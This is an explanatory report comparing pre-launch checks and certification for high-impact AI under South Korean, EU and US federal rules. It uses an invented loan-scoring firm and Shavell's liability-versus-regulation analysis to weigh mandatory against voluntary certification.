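# Certifying high-impact AI services: how thorough the checks should be and how to keep the market open

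## What is being certified, and what do the terms mean?

AI certification is a procedure in which an independent body examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and formally states that it meets written requirements. The procedure is much older than AI. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) lists among its established uses the US Energy Star label for household appliances and ISO 9001, a standard for quality management in supply chains. Interest in extending certification to AI centres on uses where a wrong output can cause someone to lose a loan, a job, medical care or their life. Several governments now list such uses in law or policy.

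### High-impact AI

Korean law and US federal policy call these uses "high-impact AI", and the European Union calls them "high-risk AI". South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, though the ministry in charge is deferring most fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 2 of the Act, which a Georgetown University research centre has translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that somebody uses in one of these areas:

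- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision and running of health care services
- medical devices, including digital ones
- safe management of nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric information for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
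- major operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school
- any other area that a presidential decree adds

Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a Korean law firm's commentary on the ministry's guidelines, describes a two-step test. The first step is whether the system is used in a listed area. The second is whether the particular system is likely to have a significant impact or pose a significant risk, which depends on the right at stake and on how much the use increases the danger to it. A company that is unsure may ask the ministry. The news site Digital Today reports that the government currently counts self-driving vehicles from Level 4 upwards, but that the industry expects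 the scope to widen quickly.

The EU's category is close to Korea's. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act lists eight areas, including credit scoring, hiring, education and the safety components of power, water and road traffic, with separate entries for migration and the courts. The US federal category depends on whether an AI output is a principal basis for a consequential decision. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), limits the category to AI that federal agencies develop, buy or use, or that others use on their behalf.

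In all three places, the label applies to a use, not to a model. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Essential Services*, treats a system as high-risk if it turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a creditworthiness score for a mortgage decision. A system that helps the same person fill in the application form is not high-risk, and neither is one that only values the house, though one language model could do all three jobs. Human approval doesn't necessarily change the classification. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Scott Kupor (2026), who directs the US government's personnel office, calls the federal test "functional, not formal". He explains that an AI output can still be the principal basis for a decision an official has approved, if the reasons did not come from the official's own reading of the record. A certificate that names a model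 but not its use would therefore leave out most of what a regulator wants to know.

### An invented firm

The firm in this example and all its figures are fictional. It has 12 employees, yearly revenue of €1 million and monthly spending of €150,000. It sells banks a service that scores loan applicants. Its software sends each application to a large laboratory's model and converts the answer into a score; the firm has not trained a model of its own. The whole service runs on a public cloud whose operator holds security certificates.

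The firm spends €1.8 million a year, €800,000 more than its revenue, and investors have to cover the difference. This is normal for a young software company, but it means that delays cost the firm money.

In Korea the service falls under loan assessments, and the firm would count as an "AI Use Business". *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the Act uses this term for a company whose product relies on AI that others developed. In EU terms the firm is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and each bank is a deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The US federal rules would not apply to the firm unless an agency used its scores, for example in a government loan programme.

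### Checking, declaring, certifying

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard from ISO/IEC. Its broadest term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that stated requirements are fulfilled, through any mix of testing, inspection and audit. An assessment can also find that the requirements are not fulfilled. Article 3(20) of the EU AI Act, quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), defines the term for high-risk systems as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the Act's requirements.

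Verification means examining and testing a system against the requirements. ISO/IEC use the word more narrowly, for confirming claims about results already obtained, and use "validation" for claims about an intended future use. For example, verification can confirm that a credit score predicted defaults on last year's loans. A bank in another country also needs validation that the score will work for next year's applicants, because it is buying the score for that use.

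First-, second- and third-party assessment differ in who does the checking. When the loan-scoring firm tests its own service, or hires a consultant to test it under the firm's control, that is first-party assessment. When a bank vets the firm before signing a contract, that is second-party assessment, because the bank has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also counts consumer organisations and some regulators as second parties. A third-party assessor must be independent of the firm and have no user's interest in the service.

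After a service has been checked, someone states that it meets the requirements. ISO/IEC call this statement a declaration if the firm itself makes it and certification if a third party does. Accreditation is an authoritative body's confirmation that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. None of these three statements is a legal guarantee. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service is one accreditation body, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by an international working group, notes that a certifier will typically need accreditation before it can offer legitimate certificates.

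Actual usage is looser than ISO/IEC's terms, under which self-certification is a declaration. Cihon and colleagues count "self-certification" as a form of certification but warn about the conflict of interest. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a self-assessment of facial emotion recognition against a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, and concludes that the exercise does not amount to the procedure EU law requires.

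The confusion matters in practice for the CE marking, the sign on products sold in the EU. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* describes two routes to the marking for stand-alone high-risk AI. One is internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. The other is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to do such assessments. A buyer who sees only the CE marking therefore cannot assume that an outsider has examined the product.

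### Product, organisation, infrastructure

A certificate also has an object, and for an AI service there are at least three candidates.

A product certificate would cover the scoring service itself. An assessor would check whether the scores predict repayment, whether comparable applicants get similar scores, and whether the bank can give a refused applicant a reason.

A management-system certificate covers how the firm runs its processes, such as who looks for risks, who approves a release and what happens after a complaint. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known standard of this kind for AI. A firm that holds such a certificate has a documented, audited way of handling AI risks, but the certificate does not show that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The invented firm could keep immaculate records and still produce a bad score.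 A good score is also possible without records, though it probably wouldn't stay good for long.

An infrastructure certificate covers what the service runs on. The cloud operator's security certificates concern whether outsiders can get at the applicants' data, not whether the score is right. When the firm opens for business, this may be the only kind of certificate connected with its product, and a hurried buyer could easily assume it also covers the score.

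The laboratory's model fits none of these neatly. It is part of the firm's product, but the firm probably can't see how the laboratory trained it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report found in 2024 that there was no well-developed map of responsibilities across such layered systems, so an auditor could not readily tell whom to ask for proof of a given claim. If the score disadvantages older applicants, the cause might be the laboratory's training data, the firm's instructions to the model, or the bank's cut-off.

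*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes pairing two certificates under one standard, one for the management system and one for the product. There is a good case for requiring both, because neither can replace the other. A product test covers the product only at the time of testing, while a management system is supposed to keep working after the assessment. However, a team of 12 would have to go through two assessments.

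### Why buyers want certificates

A bank buying a scoring service knows much less about it than the seller does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and it makes it harder for the bank to choose a supplier and then to check that the supplier is keeping its promises. Cihon and colleagues identify two kinds of quality that make the gap especially wide. "Credence attributes" show up only as trends over many observations. Bias is an example, since it can't be proved from one refused applicant but might be from a few thousand. "Potemkin attributes", such as how much testing the firm did before launch, can't be observed from outside at all. An organised assessor can collect the thousands of cases needed to detect bias and ask the firm for its test logs.

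Certificates have commercial attractions too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* mentions reassured investors, easier entry to foreign markets and lower liability risk, but these are an advocate's expectations, not measurements. The evidence that certificates reflect real practices comes from older schemes. Cihon and colleagues report that studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have the standard's practices in place, and that companies with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations, and the companies that applied may simply have been the ones that were already well run. Some of the studies also found that firms with higher revenue tended to adopt the practices in substance, not only on paper, because they could afford to. A firm with €1 million in revenue may find that harder.

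The bank buys the loan-scoring software, but the person with the most at stake is the applicant, who may have chosen the bank and did not choose its software supplier. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reflects this difference by listing "affected persons" separately from providers and deployers. A score can also affect more than the loan. The European Commission gives the example of a credit agency that passes its scores to others, who use them to decide on housing, health care or a phone contract.

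The bank's interests only partly overlap with the applicant's. If the score leads the bank to lend to somebody who then defaults, the bank loses money and notices, but it may never find out that it turned down somebody who would have repaid, because without a loan there is no repayment record. Even a careful, well-informed bank therefore has little reason to press its supplier about wrongful refusals. This seems to be the strongest reason for not leaving the requirements to buyers and sellers alone. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report reaches a similar view by different reasoning, arguing that governments, not standards bodies, have to decide what responsible AI should achieve.

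### The two errors

Any check can go wrong by passing an unsafe system, or by keeping out or delaying a safe one.

An unsafe system can get through because the assessor misjudged it against the requirements or because the requirements didn't cover the danger. Suppose they call for equal treatment of men and women but don't mention recent immigrants, who have short credit histories. The invented firm's score could then pass an honest and competent assessment and still lead to immigrants being wrongly refused. Cihon and colleagues treat misjudgment and inadequate requirements as separate failures of certification. A more thorough assessor helps only with misjudgment, so someone has to rewrite the requirements if they are inadequate.

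Certification can also keep out a safe system in several ways. The assessor may refuse it, the certificate may come too late, or the paperwork may deter the firm from ever applying, which no statistics record. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, collects objections of this kind to mandatory certification or licensing before release. One commenter, the start-up advocacy group Engine, warned of a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Another pointed out that requiring permission could slow the correction of errors in products already in use. These are predictions from interested parties, but the point about corrections is logically sound, because if the firm finds a fault in its score and must wait for approval to fix it, the unsafe system keeps running during the delay.

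Some made-up numbers show how the two errors trade off. Suppose 100 scoring services apply and 10 of them are unsafe. The assessor passes one in five of the unsafe services and wrongly fails one in ten of the safe ones, so 2 unsafe services get certificates and 9 safe ones do not. About 2.4% of the 83 certified services are unsafe, compared with 10% of those that applied. If the assessor then raises the pass mark so that only 1 unsafe service passes but 20 safe ones fail, the change blocks one more unsafe service and 11 more safe ones. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm an unsafe service does compared with the benefit of a safe one, which will differ between loan scoring and a nuclear plant. Raising the pass mark on the same tests reduces one error but increases the other, while better tests could reduce both.

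An unsafe score mostly harms loan applicants, while shutting out a safe one harms the firm and the borrowers whom a better score would have approved. A six-month wait for the certificate would use up €400,000 of investors' money at the invented firm if its existing banks keep paying, and €900,000 if they have to stop using the service until the certificate arrives.

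## What must be checked before launch under present law?

South Korea, the European Union and the US government each require somebody to examine a high-impact AI service before it goes into use, but none requires the hypothetical loan-scoring firm to get a certificate from an outside body. In Korea and the EU, the firm checks its own service. In the US, the federal agency that wants to use the score does the checking. The EU requires an outside assessment for some other systems, mainly certain biometric systems and AI inside products such as medical devices.

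### South Korea: the firm classifies itself

Under Article 33 of the AI Basic Act, an AI business must determine in advance whether what it plans to offer counts as high-impact AI. In the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* ("The Unfamiliar Name 'High-Impact AI'"), the lawyer 정 (2026) stresses that this review is mandatory. The ministry opened an online window for classification questions on the day the Act took effect, but in its notice it asks companies to reach their own view first and to submit a question only if they still need confirmation.

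The duty falls on businesses that develop AI and on businesses that build services on somebody else's AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* treats this as a split between developers and deployers. But according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the Korean categories do not match the EU's "provider" and "deployer", and a business in either EU category could fall into either Korean one. The invented firm, a provider in the EU and an "AI Use Business" in Korea, must still do the review.

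The firm clearly meets the first part of the two-step test, because the Act names loan assessments. This part depends on where the AI is used, not on the company's industry, so a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI also meets it. The second part, significance, takes more judgment. Under the ministry's guidelines, it depends on how far the risk reaches, how serious and frequent it is, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a person actually intervenes. 정 contrasts software that corrects typing errors in a CV with software that ranks the candidates and so in effect determines who is rejected.

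A score that decides which applicants a bank turns down looks much more like the ranking. The firm might argue that a loan officer makes the final decision, but this probably won't help if officers usually follow the score. According to the column, a screen with only an "approve" button can even count against a company, as evidence that the human check was a formality.

Other financial services are harder to classify. The Act's wording is "such as employment and loan assessments", which the column suggests could also cover promotions and insurance underwriting. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, was less sure at a November seminar. Kang listed insurance pricing and automated investing as open questions, and asked how much weight an AI score must carry in a human decision before the system counts as high-impact. Some companies are considering their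 own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but don't meet the legal definition.

Whatever the firm concludes, it should write down its reasons. If it decides its system is not high-impact and keeps no record of why, it cannot later prove that it did the review.

If the firm is still unsure, it can send the ministry a description of the service and an outline of the training data. Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer. 정 notes that the ministry can extend this period and advises companies to allow for it in their launch schedule. A 30-day wait would cost the invented firm about €67,000 of investors' money if its existing banks keep paying, or €150,000 if it has no income yet. The ministry's support desk gives free advice in the meantime, but this does not settle the classification.

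### What a high-impact business must do in Korea

Once the firm has classified its score as high-impact, Article 34 applies. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act and the decree now in force, gives these duties:

- set up and run a risk management plan
- set up a plan for explaining the AI's results
- protect users
- have people manage and supervise the system
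- keep documents that prove all this for five years

The firm must also publish the main points of the risk and explanation plans, its user protection measures, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. It may leave out trade secrets.

The explanation plan will be the hardest requirement for a firm of this kind to meet. It has to cover the main criteria behind a result and, as far as this is technically possible, give an overview of the training data, but the firm did not choose the training data of the laboratory's model. 정 recommends a contract clause that entitles the buyer of a model to the developer's own classification and the evidence for it, because a company benefits from a duty somebody else has carried out only if it can prove that this was done. A 12-person firm may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause from a large laboratory.

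Nothing in this list sets a minimum standard of performance. The firm must have a plan for managing risk, but the Act does not limit how often the score may be wrong or how far its error rates may differ between groups of applicants. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the US technology policy institute ITIF, makes this its main objection to Articles 33 to 35. It expects companies to produce compliance files without improving their systems, and proposes that each ministry set measurable outcomes for AI in its own field. The institute generally favours lighter regulation, but here it objects that a bad product could pass the checks.

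Article 35 says a business "shall endeavor" to do an impact assessment in advance, studying how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum reads this as voluntary. According to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025), the draft decree expected the assessment to cover who might be affected (including groups with particular characteristics), which rights are at stake, and how large the social and economic effects could be. For the loan score, the assessment would be a natural place to notice the recent immigrants with short credit histories. The draft also expected plans for reducing the harm, according to ITIF, and let the business do the assessment itself or hire somebody. As an incentive, government agencies must give priority to products whose makers have done an assessment.

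The law may also leave a gap on the bank's side. Businesses must tell users in advance that a service runs on high-impact AI, but Shin & Kim explain that a "user" is whoever receives the AI product or service. The invented firm supplies the bank, so its notice would go to the bank, and whether the loan applicant is told would depend on the bank's own duties. Kang raised a closely related case, reported by 김, in which a lender builds its own scoring AI. The lender could argue that it provides its customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell them. Kang did not claim that this reading is correct, but said that the wording allows it and that lawmakers should close the gap. An applicant who doesn't know about the AI would find it harder to challenge its result.

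### Article 30: what "endeavour" means for certification

Certification itself comes up in Article 30. The official English heading, as the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has it, is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". The word "support" describes most of the article, which has four paragraphs:

1. The minister *may* support verification and certification that organisations undertake voluntarily, for example by distributing guidelines, backing research, helping with test equipment and training specialists.
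2. The minister *may* give small and medium-sized companies information, administrative help and money if they want to have their AI verified or certified.
3. A business that offers high-impact AI *shall endeavour* to obtain verification or certification in advance.
4. State bodies that want to use high-impact AI *shall give priority consideration* to products and services that have been through it.

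So the support is at the minister's discretion, and the Act gives a firm instruction only to public buyers. The business has a duty to try to get certified, but none of the Act's grounds for a fine covers a failure to try. *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, quotes the same "endeavour" wording but places it in Article 31. It concludes that the Act does not require anybody to use certified systems. The invented firm could launch its score uncertified, and it would mainly risk losing a public customer such as a state-owned bank.

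This preference could easily be confused with a newer one in public purchasing. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a draft amendment to the decree, due to take effect on 21 July 2026, under which public bodies would give priority to AI products confirmed by an industry association. The measure is meant to promote the industry. The association confirms only that a product uses AI, so a vendor's confirmation letter is not evidence that the product is safe.

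When the ministry released the draft decree in September 2025, it announced consulting and financial help for voluntary certification and for impact assessments, according to Chambers and Partners. Whether this support is enough, or whether the law should require certification, is a separate question.

### Fines, the grace period and the criteria

The maximum fine is 30 million won, which Lee-Makiyama and colleagues convert to about €21,500. The invented firm spends that much in a little over four days. The ministry can fine a business only for failing to give users advance notice of the AI, failing to name a representative in Korea if it is a large foreign business, or disobeying a corrective order. If the firm skipped its risk management plan, the ministry would have to find out and order it to correct this, and could fine it only if it ignored the order.

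The consequence of never doing the Article 33 review is less clear. Shin & Kim list the corrective order as the sanction for Articles 33 to 35 together. But the Future of Privacy Forum's list of breaches the ministry can investigate includes the safety duties for high-impact AI and not the review. The difference may be small in practice, because a firm that wrongly skipped the review will usually have neglected Article 34 as well.

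Most enforcement is suspended for now. According to the International Trade Administration, the grace period of at least a year that the Ministry of Science and ICT announced in November 2025 covers the ministry's investigations as well as fines, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties themselves still apply, so a firm that has done nothing is already breaking the law, although the ministry is unlikely to act against it. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, argues that the maximum fine would mean little to a medium-sized or large company even without the grace period, and recommends phasing in higher penalties.

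Businesses seem to be struggling more with the meaning of the rules than with the threat of fines. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. The largest group, 212, concerned transparency, for example how to label AI-generated content. Another 117, about a quarter, asked whether a system was high-impact. These figures leave out companies that misclassified a system without asking, which matter more for safety. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply, but that was before the Act applied and before the final guidelines.

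The government has begun revising the guidelines on what counts as high-impact. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports a target of January 2027 and a deadline of the first half of 2027, with medicine and transport among the fields where the ministry wants to reduce confusion. The grace period could also end in January 2027, so unless the ministry extends it, companies may face fines some months before they see the new criteria. Sun Ji-won, a law professor whom 조 quotes, argues that "significant impact" can be interpreted differently, and that the test should be in binding law rather than guidelines so that companies can predict the result.

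### The EU: most providers assess themselves

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out who must assess a high-risk system before it goes on the market. For credit scoring and nearly everything else in Annex III, it requires the provider to do the assessment through internal control, without a notified body.

Korea requires no third-party assessment, and the EU requires none for loan scoring. Lee-Makiyama and colleagues call the EU procedure a licensing regime in all but name and contrast it with Korea's, but the contrast doesn't hold for loan scoring. There, the two differ in how much the firm must demonstrate in its own assessment, roughly as follows.

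1. The firm classifies its service. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that only do minor or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people, and a credit score does that.
2. It brings the service into line with Articles 8 to 15. These cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the bank, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
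3. It follows Annex VI, which has three checks. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the service meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the service after launch match what it has documented.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the service in an EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years.

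No official reads the file before launch unless an authority asks for it. If the firm has misjudged its own score, the procedure has no step at which someone else would notice. The procedure does produce a signed statement and a file that an authority can use against the firm later.

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a deployer of a credit-scoring system, such as a bank, must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and notify the authority of the result. Korea only asks the AI business to try to carry out a corresponding assessment. The EU is clearly stricter on this point, and it puts the duty on the party that knows who the applicants are and what the cut-off score is.

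#### When a notified body takes part

Biometric systems, the first area in Annex III, have a different rule. A provider of face recognition, for example, may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the EU has officially cited it, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities take it to meet the matching legal requirement. A provider without such a standard to follow must go to a notified body under Annex VII.

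Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can demand more evidence or run tests itself, and it returns for periodic audits. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for systems in Annex III. For biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a public supervisor replaces the notified body.

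The Commission can also move other Annex III uses to this route by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Loan scoring could therefore one day need an outside assessor without a new law.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure. For example, software that reads X-rays is a medical device. If medical device law already requires a notified body to assess it, that body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. The AI counts as high-risk by this path only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still do so, provided that it also follows standards or common specifications covering all of the AI requirements. Cars, aircraft and trains follow their own approval rules instead, and the EU has to write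 the AI requirements into those rules.

#### Dates and missing standards

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including loan scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Lee had cited the EU's phased timetable as a model for Korea in early July, weeks before the EU changed it.

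A loan-scoring firm that launches in Korea and the EU today has legal duties in Korea, though there is little enforcement, and does not yet have to do a conformity assessment in the EU. Systems already on the EU market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives firms some reason to launch early, though a scoring system built on an AI laboratory's model may soon change.

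Late standards were a main reason for the postponement. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment only in October 2025. A finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. National governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that designate notified bodies, and many were late.

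These delays affect providers differently. The invented firm doesn't need a notified body, so a shortage of them doesn't affect it. Without standards, though, it would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means for a credit score, with no assurance that an authority will agree. A face-recognition company would be worse off, because without standards it loses the right to assess itself and has to find a notified body when there may be few to choose from.

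#### EU fines for a small firm

Lee-Makiyama and colleagues compare Korea's maximum fine with the EU's €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but that EU maximum is for banned practices. For breaches of the provider's duties for high-risk AI, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies). The invented firm's maximum fine in the EU would therefore be €30,000, or 3% of its revenue, which is of the same order as in Korea. For a company with billions in revenue, the EU maximum would be far higher than Korea's. The invented firm has more to fear from the EU authorities' power to order a system off the market, since it has only one product.

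### US federal agencies: the buyer checks

The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, binds federal agencies but not their suppliers. It presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits such as loans. If an agency that guarantees loans wanted to use the hypothetical firm's score, it would have to follow the memo's minimum practices unless it documented why the presumption was wrong. State law is separate, and California's 2026 laws deal with AI auditors.

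Two of these practices come before launch. The agency must test the system under conditions that reflect real use, and prepare a plan for reducing the risks. If the supplier won't reveal its model or data, the agency can send test cases to the service and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results. These methods would suit the invented firm, which could not open up the laboratory's model.

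The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the plans for reassessment. An agency reviewer who did not work on the system gives an opinion, and an official accepts the remaining risk in writing. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, ensure that people can intervene, offer those affected a way to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public.

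In ISO/IEC's terms, this is second-party assessment. As a user, the agency has a reason to test the tool properly because it will have to live with a bad score, but if it has already decided it wants the tool, it also has a reason to be satisfied quickly. The internal reviewer offers some protection against this, but less than an outside assessor would.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the required practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track these waivers and report them to OMB. Because the officer works for the agency that wants the waiver, effective oversight depends heavily on whether OMB and the public examine the reasons. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer has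 approved them.

The memo gave agencies 180 days to publish plans for complying and a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. Some agencies have turned the memo into detailed rules for their own field, as the government's personnel office did in Kupor's guidance on hiring. These plans and rules describe procedures, so they are evidence that agencies have organised to do the checks, but an outsider can't tell from them whether an agency tested a given system well or whether any system failed. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver. The memo sets no fine for the agency or the supplier, but the invented firm would lose the customer.

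### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who checks | When | Against what | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, loan scoring | The firm; the ministry confirms the classification on request | Before offering the service, since 22 January 2026 | The two-step test (Article 33) and the duties of Article 34; certification and impact assessment are "endeavour" only | Corrective order, then up to 30 million won for disobeying it; largely deferred until January 2027 at the earliest |
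| EU, loan scoring | The firm, by internal control | Before market entry, from 2 December 2027 | Articles 8 to 15, plus quality management under Article 17 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (for small firms, the lower of the two); removal from the market |
| EU, biometric systems | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body or, for police and migration uses, a public supervisor | Before market entry, from 2 December 2027 | As for loan scoring | As for loan scoring |
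| EU, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, usually a notified body | Before market entry, from 2 August 2028 | The product law and the AI Act's requirements together | As for loan scoring, plus the product law's own sanctions |
| US federal agencies | The agency, with an internal reviewer | Before the agency uses the system; existing uses by 3 April 2026 | The minimum practices of M-25-21, unless waived | The agency must stop using the system; no fine |

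## Should a certificate be required, or only encouraged?

Korea, the EU and the US government all let the hypothetical firm sell its loan score without an outside certificate. Lawmakers could require one before sale, leave certification voluntary, reward it in public purchasing, or do without it and let people who are harmed sue afterwards.

### What each design gives a firm reason to do

If a certificate is compulsory, a firm must meet the requirements before it can earn anything. It will want to meet them quickly, because waiting costs money, but it has little reason to exceed them. It may also try to describe its product as something the rule doesn't cover.

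If certification is voluntary, a firm applies only if it expects to pass and expects the certificate to bring in more profit than the assessment costs. It can also choose which qualities to certify, and will prefer those that banks notice and pay for.

A preference in public purchasing leaves the choice with the firm but makes a certificate more valuable. Suppose an assessment costs €60,000, a contract with a state-owned bank would bring €200,000 in profit, and the preference raises the firm's chance of winning it from 20% to 40%. The certificate is then worth €40,000 in that tender, so the firm would need two such tenders to justify getting certified. The incentive is strongest where public bodies are the main buyers, as with software that checks benefit claims, and a firm that sells only to private lenders has no such incentive. Korea's Act uses this design but doesn't quantify "priority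 consideration", so a Korean firm can't do this calculation with any confidence. The minimum practices for US federal agencies go further and amount to compulsion in one part of the market.

Under liability alone, a firm pays no assessment fee, doesn't wait for an assessor, and decides for itself how to reduce the risk. Its incentive is the damages it expects to pay. Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes two liability rules. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts expect. A firm facing a negligence rule might get certified voluntarily, to have evidence of its care.

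### Shavell's four factors

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, had earlier compared liability with safety standards that apply before any harm occurs. His paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), was published in a law journal in 1984 and lists four factors that decide which works better.

1. Who knows the risks? Liability leaves decisions about care to the firm, which is an advantage if the firm knows more than the regulator. The loan-scoring firm knows its own software better than any ministry does, but it can't see how the laboratory trained the underlying model. A regulator with data from many lenders might also notice a pattern that no single bank could see. This factor does not clearly favour either side.
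2. Can the injurer pay? A firm that loses €800,000 a year probably can't compensate thousands of people.
3. Will anybody sue? A refused applicant rarely knows that a score was the reason, let alone that a better score would have led to approval. The loss to one person may also be smaller than a lawyer's bill.
4. What does the system cost to run? Certification costs money for every service, including the safe ones, while courts cost money only after harm. Lawsuits are expensive when they do happen. Shavell's 2008 survey puts the administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Even so, this factor probably favours liability, because most services would never end up in court.

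*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the middle two factors into a formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. Society is best off when *x* + *p(x)* · *h* is as small as possible. But a firm with assets *y* that faces a probability *q* of being sued minimises *x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), so it behaves as if the harm were only *q* times *h*, or *q* times *y* if its assets are smaller than the harm.

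Some made-up figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose a faulty score would wrongly refuse 2,000 applicants at a cost of €1,000 each, or €2 million in total. The firm has only €600,000 in assets and a 10% chance of being sued for the whole harm, so it would expect to pay €60,000, or 3% of the harm. If a €100,000 bias test would remove a 20% risk of this fault, it would prevent €400,000 of expected harm but save the firm only €12,000, so the firm would not buy it.

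In this example, the low chance of a lawsuit matters more than the firm's limited assets. Testing would save a company with unlimited assets €40,000 in expected damages, so it would skip the test too. If a lawsuit were certain, testing would save even the small firm €120,000, and it would buy the test. The argument for checking loan scores before launch therefore applies to suppliers of every size.

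Prior standards also have a weakness in Shavell's model, because the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do. It therefore sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harms are spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability does better than this standard if firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard does better if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

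Often the best answer is to combine a legal minimum standard with liability. In the $80,000 case, the ideal standard drops to $70, because fear of a lawsuit makes most firms spend more than that anyway. In the $60,000 case, it stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing. The numbers are only illustrations, but the same reasoning suggests that if loan applicants rarely sue over their scores, a modest minimum backed by liability won't protect them, and the standard has to be good enough without lawsuits.

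### Small firms that cannot pay

A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. People who worry about start-ups often want the law to exempt them, but Shavell's analysis of this problem is a reason to require certificates from them too.

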